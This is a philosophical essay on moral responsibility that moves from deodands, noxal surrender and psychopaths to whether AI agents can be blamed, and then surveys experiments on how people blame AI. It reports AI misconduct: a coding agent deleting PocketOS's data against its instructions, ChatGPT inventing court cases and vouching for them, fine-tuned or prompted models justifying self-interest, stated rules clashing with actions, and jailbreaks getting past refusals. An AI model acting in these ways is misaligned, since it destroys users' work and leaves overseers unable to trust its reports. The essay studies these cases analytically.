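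In England, the Crown could claim an animal or moving object that had killed someone, or its value, as a *deodand*, meaning something to be given to God. An inquest jury set the value. After a fatal railway accident at Sonning in 1841, jurors set the deodand on the engine and its wagons at about £1,000. Presumably none of them thought the engine was guilty. The deodand had become something like a fine on the owner, in this case the railway company, imposed without proof of fault. In 1846, Parliament abolished deodands and let bereaved families claim compensation from anyone whose wrongful act or neglect had caused the death.

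Under the Roman rule of *noxal surrender*, an owner whose slave or animal had done damage could either pay for the damage or hand the slave or animal over to the victim. The jurist Gaius explained that it would be unfair for a slave's wrongdoing to cost the owner more than the slave was worth. In *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that surrender came first, to let victims take revenge on whatever had hurt them, and that payment began as a way to buy off the victims.

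Roman jurists distinguished slaves from animals. Ulpian wrote that an animal cannot commit a legal wrong because it lacks reason. A slave could commit one, and if his owner later freed him, the victim could sue him directly. The slave was therefore a responsible agent even before he was freed. His owner answered for him because of the slave's legal status, not because the slave lacked reason. Noxal surrender, in which an owner handed over the slave or animal that caused the harm instead of paying damages, thus treated two different cases the same way.

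### Whether psychopaths are responsible

Toddlers and dogs are easy cases because they lack so many of the relevant abilities, but psychopaths are harder. Psychologists usually identify psychopaths with Robert Hare's checklist of traits, which include superficial charm, habitual lying, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy or remorse. Sinnott-Armstrong writes in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* that they make up less than 1 per cent of the population but commit a very large share of violent crime.

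Philosophers often consider a simplified case in which someone reasons well about how to get what he wants but cannot see another person's pain as a reason not to cause it. They disagree about whether this general ability to reason is enough to make him morally accountable or whether he would also need moral competence.

Shoemaker and Neil Levy think moral competence is necessary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their argument, a psychopath fails to respect people, but this need not amount to the *disrespect* that justifies blame, because disrespect requires the ability to understand the norms one violates. In *Psychopaths and blame* (2014), Levy compares the psychopath to an anthropologist who knows a community's rules but does not consider them binding on her. If she breaks one, her action expresses little of moral significance, setting aside any distress it causes.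 Levy thinks psychopaths relate to rules against harming people in roughly this way. They may knowingly ignore a victim's suffering, but they do not recognise it as a moral reason.

The evidence that psychopaths regard morality as mere convention is mixed. Children as young as three agree that talking in class would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it, but deny that hitting would be. In the 1990s, James Blair found that a small group of imprisoned psychopaths did not reliably draw this distinction. However, they tended to treat *all* rules as ones that no authority could waive, whereas people who regard morality as mere convention would be expected to treat moral rules as ones that an authority could waive. Blair suspected that they were trying to appear reformed.

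Aharoni and colleagues removed that incentive by telling prisoners that exactly half of the listed acts were wrong whatever the rules said. Psychopathy then made no difference to how well the prisoners sorted the acts. Levy replies that these prisoners had to predict what most people would think, which requires knowing how people use moral language but not sharing their moral beliefs. Levy's criticism is fair, but it does not make Blair's results any clearer.

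Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators wanted to measure attitudes that prisoners could not easily fake, so they tested whether words such as "murder" automatically prompted negative responses in under a second. They did in prisoners low in psychopathy, but the effect was much weaker or absent in those high in psychopathy, who still responded normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating them. The result is suggestive, but someone can lack an automatic reaction and still have the capacity to appreciate that something is wrong, as might be true of an experienced homicide detective who reacts less to the word "murder".

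Levy's second argument rests on evidence that some psychopaths have trouble remembering their past and imagining their future. One prisoner said he intended to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he was qualified for none of these jobs. Levy infers that such people do not fully grasp what it is to have a life with plans, and so cannot intend the special harm of wrecking such a life. But someone can plan badly and still understand other people's plans well enough to exploit them, as successful swindlers do. Levy accepts that more capable psychopaths may deserve more blame, and concludes that blame should be reduced for many psychopaths and perhaps removed for some.

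Like his fellow attributionists T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, Talbert (2021) argues in *Psychopaths and Symmetry* that psychopaths are accountable for cruelty that is attributable to them. When a psychopath hurts someone to get their money, he judges that the victim's pain is no reason to stop. The victim can reasonably object to that judgement even if the psychopath never thinks about it in moral terms. On this view, blame can be a protest against how the psychopath treated the victim.

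Gary Watson tested this reasoning with an imaginary creature called Psychlops, which can judge only that food is tasty and that tasty food is worth getting. If it kills someone for food, its action implies that the death does not matter, but Watson considers the creature too simple to be malicious. Talbert answers that psychopaths live among us as colleagues and relatives, weigh many kinds of reasons, and can oppose what other people want just because those people want it. Watson agrees that this makes psychopaths cruel, but he denies that they are accountable, because they cannot recognise the demands others would be making of them.

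Dana Nelkin denies that psychopaths are even cruel. She imagines a psychopath who enjoys seeing other people have a good time. She argues that he isn't kind, because he does nothing for their sake, and that by symmetry a psychopath who enjoys other people's pain isn't cruel. Talbert replies that something like gratitude toward the first psychopath would still be appropriate. When a stranger does us a favour and says it was a pleasure, we don't withdraw our thanks, even if we believe it.

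Talbert's most effective argument compares two attackers who knowingly injure you to get what they want, without considering whether this is justified. The first could have recognised that it was wrong, but the second is a psychopath and could not. Nelkin contrasts psychopaths with people who understand moral reasons and do not care about them, but the first attacker did not have those reasons in mind either. Talbert doubts that an ability the first attacker never used could make his action express something so different that only he deserves resentment.

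This is hard to answer if blame is only a response to what an action expresses. But the ability matters to the argument from fairness even when it is unused. We can reasonably demand that the first attacker think about what he is doing, because he is able to, so he cannot object to blame on the grounds that the psychopath can. Talbert's case is therefore stronger for private resentment and protest than for punishment. He also suggests that if resentment requires its target to be morally competent, victims could feel a closely related emotion that does not.

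All these philosophers can accept that responsibility is a precondition for accountability. Talbert thinks psychopaths are responsible and so can be blamed, while Levy thinks they are not responsible, or are less so, and so should not be fully blamed.

Courts generally convict psychopaths, who usually know that their crimes are illegal and so do not qualify for the insanity defense under the M'Naghten test. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that they should qualify under tests that excuse defendants who cannot appreciate that their acts are wrong. The Model Penal Code rules this out for many of them because it does not count an abnormality as a mental disease or defect if it shows only in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct. In *Legal Responsibility*, Shaw suggests that a reasonable doubt about a psychopath's capacity for moral understanding should be enough for exemption. Because the evidence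 about that capacity is unclear, this standard would probably exempt many more people than the present rules do. Neither writer would simply release dangerous offenders, and Sinnott-Armstrong recommends secure facilities that focus on management and treatment.

### Restraint without desert

Confining people who do not deserve punishment needs a justification of its own. Pereboom and the philosopher Gregg Caruso find one in public health. Caruso (2023), in *Rejecting Retributivism*, sets out Pereboom's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

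1. Criminals are not responsible for their actions in the sense that would make them deserve blame or punishment.
2. Many carriers of dangerous diseases are not responsible in any sense for being infected.
3. It is still sometimes permissible to quarantine them, because people have a right to protect themselves and others.
4. For similar reasons, it can be permissible to detain dangerous criminals.

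Pereboom and Caruso apply the first premise to everyone, because they doubt that any human has the necessary free will. Readers who reject that premise can still apply the rest of the argument to people who are not responsible agents.

The right to self-defence also limits what the state may do to dangerous people who are not responsible for their actions. Under Caruso's principle of least infringement, the state must use the least restrictive measure that protects the public. It does not quarantine people for a common cold, and it might likewise need only to monitor a minor offender. The state must also try to rehabilitate those it detains, as it would try to cure a patient in quarantine. If someone can never safely be released, the state may not make their life any more miserable than safety requires. For example, a hospital could keep a deluded attacker in a locked ward, but it could not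 take away his books to punish him for his victim's death.

Kelly McCormick objects that Pereboom and Caruso's model seems to permit detaining people before they have done anything. Retributivists, who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer, can say that an innocent person does not deserve detention, but Pereboom and Caruso reject the idea of desert. McCormick is particularly worried about young people whom doctors consider likely to become violent psychopaths.

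Caruso (2023), in *Preemptive Incapacitation, Victim's Rights, Desert, and Respect for Persons*, replies that people can be innocent simply because they have not committed the crime, and that self-defence does not justify detaining people who pose no threat. Predictions of violence often wrongly identify people as dangerous, and governments would probably misuse a power to act on them. He therefore favours a "presumption of harmlessness" for people who have not committed a crime. Psychologists diagnose psychopathy only in adults, and some children with the early signs, called callous-unemotional traits, never develop it. He recommends treatments that respect these children's autonomy and address their current behaviour, though he admits that even identifying them may stigmatise them.

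Caruso makes an exception for a man who has been drugged against his will and is virtually certain to commit a murder within the next week. Nobody has an antidote, and monitoring would not stop him. Caruso thinks it is permissible to lock him up for the week, and says the retributivists he has asked agree. This man's case is distinctive because the murder is nearly certain and because the drug has taken away his ability to respond to reasons. Caruso compares him to people courts already commit to hospital because they are seriously mentally ill and an imminent danger.

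Under this exception, people who are not responsible agents have less protection against preventive detention than people who are. They also lose the limit that desert places on a sentence. In 1975, police in Washington, D.C., arrested Michael Jones for trying to steal a jacket from a department store, an offence with a maximum sentence of one year. He was found not guilty by reason of insanity and sent to a psychiatric hospital. After more than a year, he asked to be released. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the government could hold him until he was no longer mentally ill or no longer dangerous, however long that took. On the quarantine model, the government would also have had to show that nothing less restrictive than a hospital ward would protect the public from him.

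## Whether AI systems meet the conditions of responsibility

The reasons for exempting children and animals from blame may not apply to AI systems. A language model can explain why hitting is wrong, which neither a toddler nor a dog can do. However, a dog wants things and feels pain, and it is doubtful whether a language model does either.

The systems in question are mostly agents like the one that deleted PocketOS's data. Such an agent combines a large language model (LLM), which generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, with software that lets the text trigger actions, such as running a command. Depending on the theory, moral responsibility can require control, knowledge, moral competence, a will of one's own, the ability to give one's actual reasons, and an identity that lasts from the act to the blame. If responsibility does require one of these and AI agents lack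 it, the precondition claim rules out holding them morally accountable.

### Control

Fischer and Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) gives the most influential account of control, which is based on responsiveness to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the musician Frank Zappa playing the banjo. If Jimi Hendrix had walked into the studio and asked him to play the guitar, Zappa would gladly have switched. His playing responds to reasons, unlike the behaviour of someone under hypnosis, who would carry on regardless.

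Suppose a demon, Jerry Garcia, wants Zappa to play the banjo and will manipulate him if he shows any sign of stopping. Zappa never does, so Garcia never intervenes. Zappa could not have done otherwise, but he played for his own reasons and still seems responsible for playing. Fischer and Ravizza therefore look at the process that actually produced the action, which they call the *mechanism*, and ask whether it would have responded to different reasons if nobody had interfered.

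They think requiring a mechanism that always follows the best reasons would be too strict, since that would excuse everyone who is weak-willed. But a mechanism that responds only to one strange reason is not enough. They settle on *moderate* reasons-responsiveness, which requires a person to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral reasons, and to be capable of acting on them. If Zappa would stop playing for $100 but not for $200, he would not understand how reasons fit together.

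Fischer and Ravizza meant their account to be compatible with determinism, so being software does not by itself make an AI agent fail this test. Coding agents clearly respond to many practical considerations, such as when they change what they are doing after an error message or a correction from the user. The PocketOS agent ran a command that its instructions prohibited, but one failure does not show that its mechanism was unresponsive, any more than one broken promise shows this about a person.

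The pattern is less orderly when the reasons are moral. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, assigned blame in the original posts and in versions that a fifth model had rewritten without changing the conflict. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which is about how often the models contradicted themselves on unchanged posts. Retelling the events from another point of view altered 24.3 per cent.

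The format of the request affected the verdicts even more. In a separate test of 1,200 posts, the researchers varied where the instructions appeared and whether the explanation came before the verdict. Verdicts agreed across these formats only 67.6 per cent of the time, although neither change is a reason to blame a different person.

These results count against the models, but not decisively. The verdicts were least stable in ambiguous cases, where people might also waver, and all four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Moderate responsiveness does not require perfect consistency. We would need to know how often people change their verdicts when they read the same rewrites before treating 24 per cent as disqualifying.

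### Knowledge of what one is doing

An agent is responsible only if it knew, or could and should have known, what it was doing and roughly what would follow. The philosopher Christian List describes this condition as having the information needed to assess one's choices morally, or reasonable access to it. A coding agent that can read the documentation before running a command usually has such access. Ignorance would be a weak excuse for a human engineer who ran an irreversible command without checking what it would erase.

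But access to information may not amount to knowledge. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) gives the example of a thermometer that displays 22°C. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but is not mistaken, because the reading means something only to the people who use it.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) discusses *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the lawyers asked it to verify the cases, it generated confident assurances that they were real. Sarma compares such output to a courtroom recording, which may contain a true sentence but, unlike a witness, has no duty to tell the truth. An AI agent with a legal database could now look the cases up, but it could know that a case was real only if it can have beliefs.

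The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the *intentional stance*, in which we treat a system as having beliefs and desires when this is the best way to predict what it will do. This often works for AI agents. Keshet replies that a successful prediction does not show that the beliefs mean anything to the system. Other philosophers think of beliefs as internal representations that guide action. Semler argues in the Oxford doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) that existing AI systems lack mental states on both views.

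People's impressions are weak evidence of whether AI systems meet the conditions of responsibility. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare the impression of a mind behind fluent text to seeing a face in a cloud, though they add that this does not make every attribution of a mind wrong. AI agents seem to meet the knowledge condition if it concerns access to information, but whether they meet it is disputed if it requires beliefs.

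### Moral competence

Susan Wolf's standard example of someone who lacks moral competence is JoJo, whose father, a sadistic dictator, raised him to rule the same way. JoJo does what he wants and is happy with who he is. But Wolf argues that it may be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to appreciate that his conduct is wrong. Language models are trained under almost the opposite influences, since their training text contains a vast amount of moral argument and most developers try to make them behave well. It is unclear whether they can treat a moral consideration as a reason or can only describe it as one.

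Most early tests could not settle this because they measured how well models predict human judgments. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models closely match people's average preferences in the Moral Machine, a study of whom a self-driving car should spare. However, the models tend to express almost absolute preferences where people's are more graded, and the match varies with the language of the prompt. Levy's objection to the test on prisoners also applies here, because a model can predict moral judgments without sharing them.

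Testing whether a model's moral outlook survives pressure is more informative. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) *fine-tuned* three small open models, meaning that they trained them further on a narrow set of examples, in this case about 2,900 everyday situations involving fairness and cheating. One version of each model learned from the ordinary norms, and another from reversed norms that favoured self-interest. The researchers then gave each version 100 dilemmas. In some, an AI system working in human resources discovers that favouritism decided an appointment, and has to either process the decision silently or leak the truth to the person who lost out.

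Two of the researchers classified 180 of the justifications that Meta's LLaMA model produced. Without special instructions, 40 per cent of the original model's justifications cited safety rules and another 40 per cent cited moral principles. After the model was trained on reversed norms, 85 per cent cited self-interest. But a system prompt, a standing instruction from the operator, could override the training. When the prompt called for honesty and fairness, all the justifications from every version cited moral principles, and when it called for the opposite, 85 per cent of even the original model's justifications cited self-interest.

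JoJo's values formed over his childhood, whereas LLaMA learned the reversed norms in at most 300 training steps, and one prompt could suspend them. This suggests that LLaMA has no settled moral outlook. Some of these justifications may be closer to role-play, as when an employee argues for a policy they reject because a manager told them to, although a morally competent employee would sometimes refuse.

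The result may not hold for the much larger models that run commercial agents. Even at a similar size, Alibaba's Qwen was more resistant, and about 70 per cent of its justifications remained moral after the same training on reversed norms. Semler concludes that existing systems have only a minimal level of the moral competence that moral agency requires. The experiments are consistent with that, but they don't rule out that more training could provide the rest.

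### Whether optimisation rules out following norms

Sarma argues that no amount of training could provide it. Developers commonly train LLMs by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the rankings as a single score, and further training adjusts the first model to raise that score. Sarma's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent that norms can govern must treat some boundaries as fixed, not as values to trade against others.
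2. It must also be able to stop when a boundary is threatened, without first working out whether stopping would score higher.
3. Training on a single score turns every boundary into a weight that something else can outweigh.
4. A system trained in this way always continues with whatever scores highest, so it never stops because going on would be wrong.
5. So norms cannot govern such a system, and it cannot be accountable for violating them.

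For the third premise, Sarma imagines a model that scores 100 points for accuracy. The model will sacrifice accuracy whenever pleasing the user earns 101. For the second, Sarma compares an autopilot that keeps calculating when its instruments contradict each other with a human pilot whose sense of alarm interrupts the calculation. If the argument succeeds and, as Gardner holds, norms apply only to those they can guide, then the PocketOS agent did not violate any norm.

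The first premise is too demanding for many human norms. People rightly break promises to save lives, and someone who weighed every value against every other might be a bad friend but would still be a responsible agent. Sarma could reply that such a person still has the capacity to treat some boundaries as fixed, but then we need a way to tell whether a system has that capacity. Sarma admits that outside observation can show that the necessary alarm is absent but can't conclusively establish that it is present, even in biological agents.

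The fourth premise seems to confuse how a system came about with how it works. A finished LLM calculates probabilities for the next token, using internal processes that training favoured, and does not compare the rewards of its possible answers. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, but it produced people who keep promises without calculating how many descendants this will bring them. Training on a score might similarly produce a process that refuses certain requests without calculating the reward for refusing.

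Sarma replies that users can often get around trained refusals with cleverly worded prompts, known as *jailbreaks*, and concludes that the refusals were only weights. But swindlers and interrogators can also talk people out of their principles, and we don't conclude that those people never had any. The fragility of the refusals is therefore a reason to distrust a model's commitments under pressure, but it doesn't show that a model could not have any.

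### A will of one's own

An agent that people can fittingly resent must have a will of its own that can show ill will or a lack of regard. Keshet's argument is mainly about this condition:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent whose actions express its commitments.
2. Such an agent needs *intrinsic intentionality*, meaning states that are about something for the agent itself, and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
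3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. LLMs lack both intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard actions as their own.
5. So LLMs are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the first premise by contrasting a liar, whose lie expresses a commitment, however bad, with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure, which expresses none. For the fourth premise, Keshet points out that LLMs learn to predict the next token from patterns in text. When they run, they calculate a probability for each possible token and usually pick one partly at random (*sampling*). The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, but this randomness is not a choice between them. Keshet thinks the same of "reasoning" models, which may generate several solutions and select the most frequent one without recognising any of them as supported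 by better reasons.

Keshet is right that randomness does not create responsibility, but it does not remove it either. Developers can also turn the randomness off by making the model always pick the most probable token. The fourth premise therefore has to rely on what happens before sampling, which Keshet describes as the statistical processing of symbols. This description may be accurate and still leave out something important, just as a description of neurons firing leaves out what a person is deciding.

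*Functionalists* hold that mental states are defined by what they do, so anything with the right organisation has them, whatever it is made of. Keshet replies that a system could match human inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. That would be a good reply to someone who cared only about behaviour, but functionalists also care about how internal states cause one another and the output. Finding that out requires studying the inside of a model, not just its training objective.

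Keshet has better evidence in how models contradict themselves. A model may assert in one context that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. The changes Nguyen and colleagues produced with a single prompt fit this description. If a person switched from moral principle to self-interest whenever someone gave them a new instruction, we would wonder which outlook, if either, was their own.

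Where a model's values came from may matter too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism*, *internalist* theories of responsibility consider only an agent's internal features, while *externalist* theories also consider how the agent came to have them. Fischer and Ravizza are externalists, since they require people to act on a mechanism that has become their own. On an externalist view, the self-interest that the researchers trained into LLaMA looks like the work of a manipulator, and the researchers would be better targets for blame than the model. An internalist would consider only what the model is like now. Externalists would need to explain how ordinary training differs from manipulation, which is hard because developers also choose the values they want a model to have.

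The PocketOS deletion gives little sign of ill will. An attributionist might say that the agent showed a lack of regard by giving too little weight to other people's data. But this weighting counts as disregard only if it reflects the agent's own judgement about what matters. A faulty thermostat responds too little to the cold without making any such judgement, and nobody has shown that AI agents make such judgements.

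### Giving one's actual reasons

A person is answerable for an action only if they can give their actual reasons for it. When Crane asked the coding agent why it had deleted the database, the agent produced an explanation, but an LLM can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Sarma cites research in which models produced valid-looking reasoning for answers that actually depended on how the prompt was framed.

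Some experiments suggest that models have limited access to their own states. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) reports that Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a running model and checked whether this influenced what the model reported about itself. Lindsey found a limited form of introspection that was highly unreliable and depended on the context. In other experiments, researchers trained models to behave in a certain way, and the models could describe that tendency when asked. This is some evidence of self-knowledge, but a model that can describe its general tendencies may not know what produced a particular command.

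Nguyen and colleagues also measured whether the rule a model stated matched the action it chose. They used 1,819 test cases for each version of LLaMA and had other AI models judge the responses. The rule and the action conflicted in 1.4 per cent of the original model's responses, 17.7 per cent after training on reversed norms and, surprisingly, 25.2 per cent after training on ordinary norms. The exact figures are not very reliable, because the two AI judges agreed only weakly on this measure, scoring 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even when a stated rule matches the action, the rule may not have helped cause it.

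The researchers argue that such rationales are still useful to a forum in Bovens's sense, which judges the explanation an actor offers. They treat the AI system as a "proxy actor", without claiming that it is a moral agent, and use its rationales to trace harmful behaviour back to the training data. An explanation made up afterwards may therefore have some value as evidence for institutional accountability, but moral answerability requires more, since the victim wants to know why the agent really acted as it did. The researchers also warn that models trained on reversed norms gave especially explicit and consistent justifications for bad actions, which could make those actions harder to challenge.

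People also misreport their motives, so the condition cannot require perfect self-knowledge. But the evidence so far provides little support for treating the reason a model gives for a particular action as its actual reason.

Fenoglio, drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, thinks that even perfect self-reports would not make an LLM accountable, because being accountable is a position in a social practice rather than an ability. Those in that position can challenge one another's claims, face sanctions and lose the right to be believed. On this view, only the humans do this when they talk to an LLM, so they bear all the accountability, however capable the model becomes.

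This explains why it feels odd to accept a coding agent's confession. But if accountability depends only on the position a community gives someone, the rats of Autun would seem to qualify, since a court made them defendants. Fenoglio could exclude the rats by saying that they could not challenge anyone's claims in return, but that is an ability, and future AI systems might have it. Fenoglio leaves open whether such systems could hold the position under different institutions.

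### Lasting identity

Blaming someone for what somebody else did is unfair, so the agent we blame must be the one who acted. When an AI agent causes harm, it is hard to say which entity acted. It could be the trained model, which runs for many customers at once. It could be a single session, which may end minutes after the harm. Or it could be the larger system that combines the model with its instructions, tools and stored memory.

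When Crane questioned the coding agent, the record of its commands could serve as its memory of the deletion. If he had opened a new session without that record, the same model would have had no memory of it. That doesn't by itself make the new session a different agent, because a man who forgets a crime may still be the one who committed it. But his body, character and relationships continue, while two sessions of the same model may share little except the trained network. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest even less continuity, since two sessions with different prompts can express sharply different values. Keshet also denies that LLMs have a unified perspective from which to endorse or disown what they produce.

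A company has similar problems, but it can remain the same company after all its staff have left, because its records, procedures and commitments continue. An AI agent with a lasting memory and stable aims could keep its identity in the same way, but someone would have to decide whether it is still the same agent after its developer replaces the underlying model.

### Companies as a model for AI

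List takes the comparison with companies much further. A company can pursue goals, sign contracts and break its promises, although it has no brain. List argues that such *group agents* can be responsible in addition to their members. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, an inquiry blamed a "disease of sloppiness" throughout the company that operated it. The faults of individual employees may not account for everything that was wrong with how the company ran its ships.

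List gives three conditions for being fit to be held responsible: moral agency, knowledge and control. Moral agency is the capacity to judge one's options as right or wrong and to respond appropriately to those judgements. A company with an ethics committee and proper procedures can meet all three conditions, because outsiders can challenge it with moral reasons and it can change course in response. List sees no reason in principle why electronic hardware should prevent an AI system from doing the same. He treats whether a particular system does so as an empirical question, and in 2021 he thought existing systems did not.

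A critic may object that a company can respond to moral reasons only because its members can. List replies that it does not matter how an entity does this. But in every moral decision a company makes, some human being understands why an option is wrong. The comparison therefore shows that a responsible agent need not be a single organism, but not that something can be responsible when no part of it understands a moral reason.

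List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies a similar approach to free will. He counts a system as having free will, in a "pragmatic and diagnostically useful sense", if it has intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control over its actions. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that LLM agents that have memory and can make and carry out plans already have free will in this functional sense. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* criticises List for conflating functional autonomy with free will.

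Even if Martela is right, functional free will would not be enough for responsibility under List's own conditions, which also require moral judgement. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* similarly argues that robots could have the relevant knowledge and control and still not seem to qualify as moral agents.

List also proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or its legal representatives, can be held responsible. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, considers it too onerous to require "moral" AI, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking an AI system's quality.

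Semler agrees with List that AI systems could in principle be moral agents but distinguishes two kinds. *Deontic* moral agents can act in ways that are morally wrong, and *responsible* moral agents can also be responsible for what they do. If this distinction is sound, a future AI system could violate a moral norm without being responsible for doing so, and the precondition claim would then rule out blaming the system. Semler thinks today's systems are neither kind of agent, so their harmful output is not a moral wrong.

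### Whether consciousness is required

*Phenomenal consciousness* is the felt side of experience, such as what it is like to be in pain. Semler argues that moral agency doesn't require it, though an AI system without it couldn't fill some roles in the moral community. List's conditions don't mention it, and Sarma deliberately sets the question aside. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* lists self-awareness or consciousness among the conditions that philosophers often propose for moral agency.

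Keshet comes close to requiring consciousness, without naming it as a premise. If a state must mean something *for the system itself*, and the system must have a first-person perspective, it is hard to see how an entirely unconscious system could qualify. A functionalist would have to explain what a state means for a system by how the system uses it.

Theories of blame also differ on whether responsibility requires consciousness. If resentment implies that the offender deserves to suffer, as Rosen holds, it would be unfitting to resent anything that could not suffer. Shoemaker's empathy condition might also require consciousness, depending on whether empathy means sharing feelings or only taking other people's interests seriously. If responsibility requires only the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, showing that an unconscious system lacks this ability would take a further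 argument.

Wallace argues that blaming people can be unfair, partly because blame harms them. Nothing obviously harms an unconscious machine, so blaming one might be fair but still pointless and unfitting.

### The verdict on each condition

| Condition | Whether AI agents in 2026 meet it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Largely in practical tasks, less clearly in moral ones | Their verdicts can change with the wording |
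| Knowledge | Yes, if access to information is enough | They may not have beliefs |
| Moral competence | Only in part | They can describe moral reasons, but small models abandon them when prompted |
| A will of one's own | Not on present evidence | Their values may be neither stable nor their own |
| Giving actual reasons | Not reliably | Their explanations may not report what caused the action |
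| Lasting identity | Not by default | It is unclear which part of the system is the agent |

Whether this makes AI agents responsible depends on which conditions are necessary. Many agents already pass Schlick and Smart's test, but dogs pass it too. Some come fairly close to meeting Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, but they would need to grasp moral reasons more consistently and act from a mechanism that is their own. Wallace also requires a grasp of moral reasons, so on his view today's agents are probably not responsible, though better models could be.

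Attributionists don't require moral competence, which is why Talbert can blame psychopaths. They could also blame an AI agent with poor moral understanding, but only if its conduct expressed its own judgements about what matters. For Shoemaker, an AI agent with no capacity for regard might one day be answerable for its judgements without being accountable. For McGeer, an agent would have to be able to learn from reproach. An AI agent may take a correction into account for the rest of a session, but if it doesn't remember the correction afterwards, it resembles the boy on the train who grows loud again, except that the agent retains nothing of the lesson.

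Keshet holds that no system that works by predicting and sampling tokens meets the conditions of responsibility, and Sarma holds the same of any system whose behaviour is fully determined by optimisation. If a later coding agent kept its moral commitments under every prompt, remembered its past mistakes and accurately reported why it had made them, List would have good reason to consider it fit to be held responsible. Keshet and Sarma would regard it as a better imitation of a responsible agent.

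## How people blame AI systems in experiments

Robert Sparrow, who argued that autonomous weapons create responsibility gaps, expected most people to "baulk" at the idea that a robot could be morally responsible for a death. If he is right, people already apply the precondition claim to machines. Psychologists test this mostly with *vignettes*, in which participants read a short fictional story and rate how much blame each party deserves. These studies are about moral accountability, though in some of them participants also answer questions about punishment or compensation.

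### Whether people blame AI systems

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story based on Sparrow's example, in which a military pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was human for some participants and an autonomous AI system for others. Participants held the AI less responsible than the human, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. But they were still willing to hold the AI morally responsible, with an average rating above the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7, although not clearly so in Japan.

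Earlier studies had also found that people blame machines. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2020), 3,315 Americans read about an offence in medicine or war by a human, an AI program or a robot. On a scale from 0 to 3, their wish to punish the offender averaged 1.42 when it was a machine and 2.41 when it was a human.

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) found a smaller difference. Its 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, depending on the version. Leaving aside the variation explained by the other factors, whether Jarvis knew about the pollution accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in blame, while the kind of agent Jarvis was accounted for only about 4 per cent.

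Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies, each with between 50 and about 160 British and American participants. In the first, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants gave the AI 78 out of 100 for blame and the user 45, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. Later studies varied the instruction and swapped the roles, with these average blame ratings:

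| Who hacked the accounts | Blame for the hacker | Blame for the one who gave the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that a human told to make money | 74 | 50 |
| A human whom an AI told to make money | 94 | 26 |
| An AI that a human told to hack accounts | 47 | 87 |
| A human whom an AI told to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |

Humans received 20 to 40 points more than AI systems in the same role. The difference was largest when the hacker was following explicit orders, perhaps because participants thought a human could have refused. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because all the stories were about hacking banks and the role-swapped versions used a separate group of participants.

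People sometimes blame a machine less than a human and sometimes more. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle and Scheutz, describes three studies in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save four. Participants blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for making the sacrifice, while the reverse was true for a human. Findings about autonomous vehicles conflict. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, by Awad and colleagues (2018), found that people blamed the machine less than the human when the two shared control and both made errors. But Carro and Lagnado cite two later studies, including one from 2025, in which people blamed the machine more.

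Bigman and colleagues found that people feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does. *For Me or Against Me?* reports that people also react less negatively to an unfavourable decision about themselves when it comes from an AI system rather than a human, because they consider the AI system's decision fairer.

Averages can hide sharp disagreement about how responsible an AI system is. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, told 122 American students about a chatbot called Dr. A.I. that recommended a dangerous home cure, after which one person died. Participants rated the chatbot's responsibility at 49 out of 100 on average, but the most common answers were 0, 50 and 100. Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, also disagreed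 about who was responsible. When a model's reasoning was opaque, 13 held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user.

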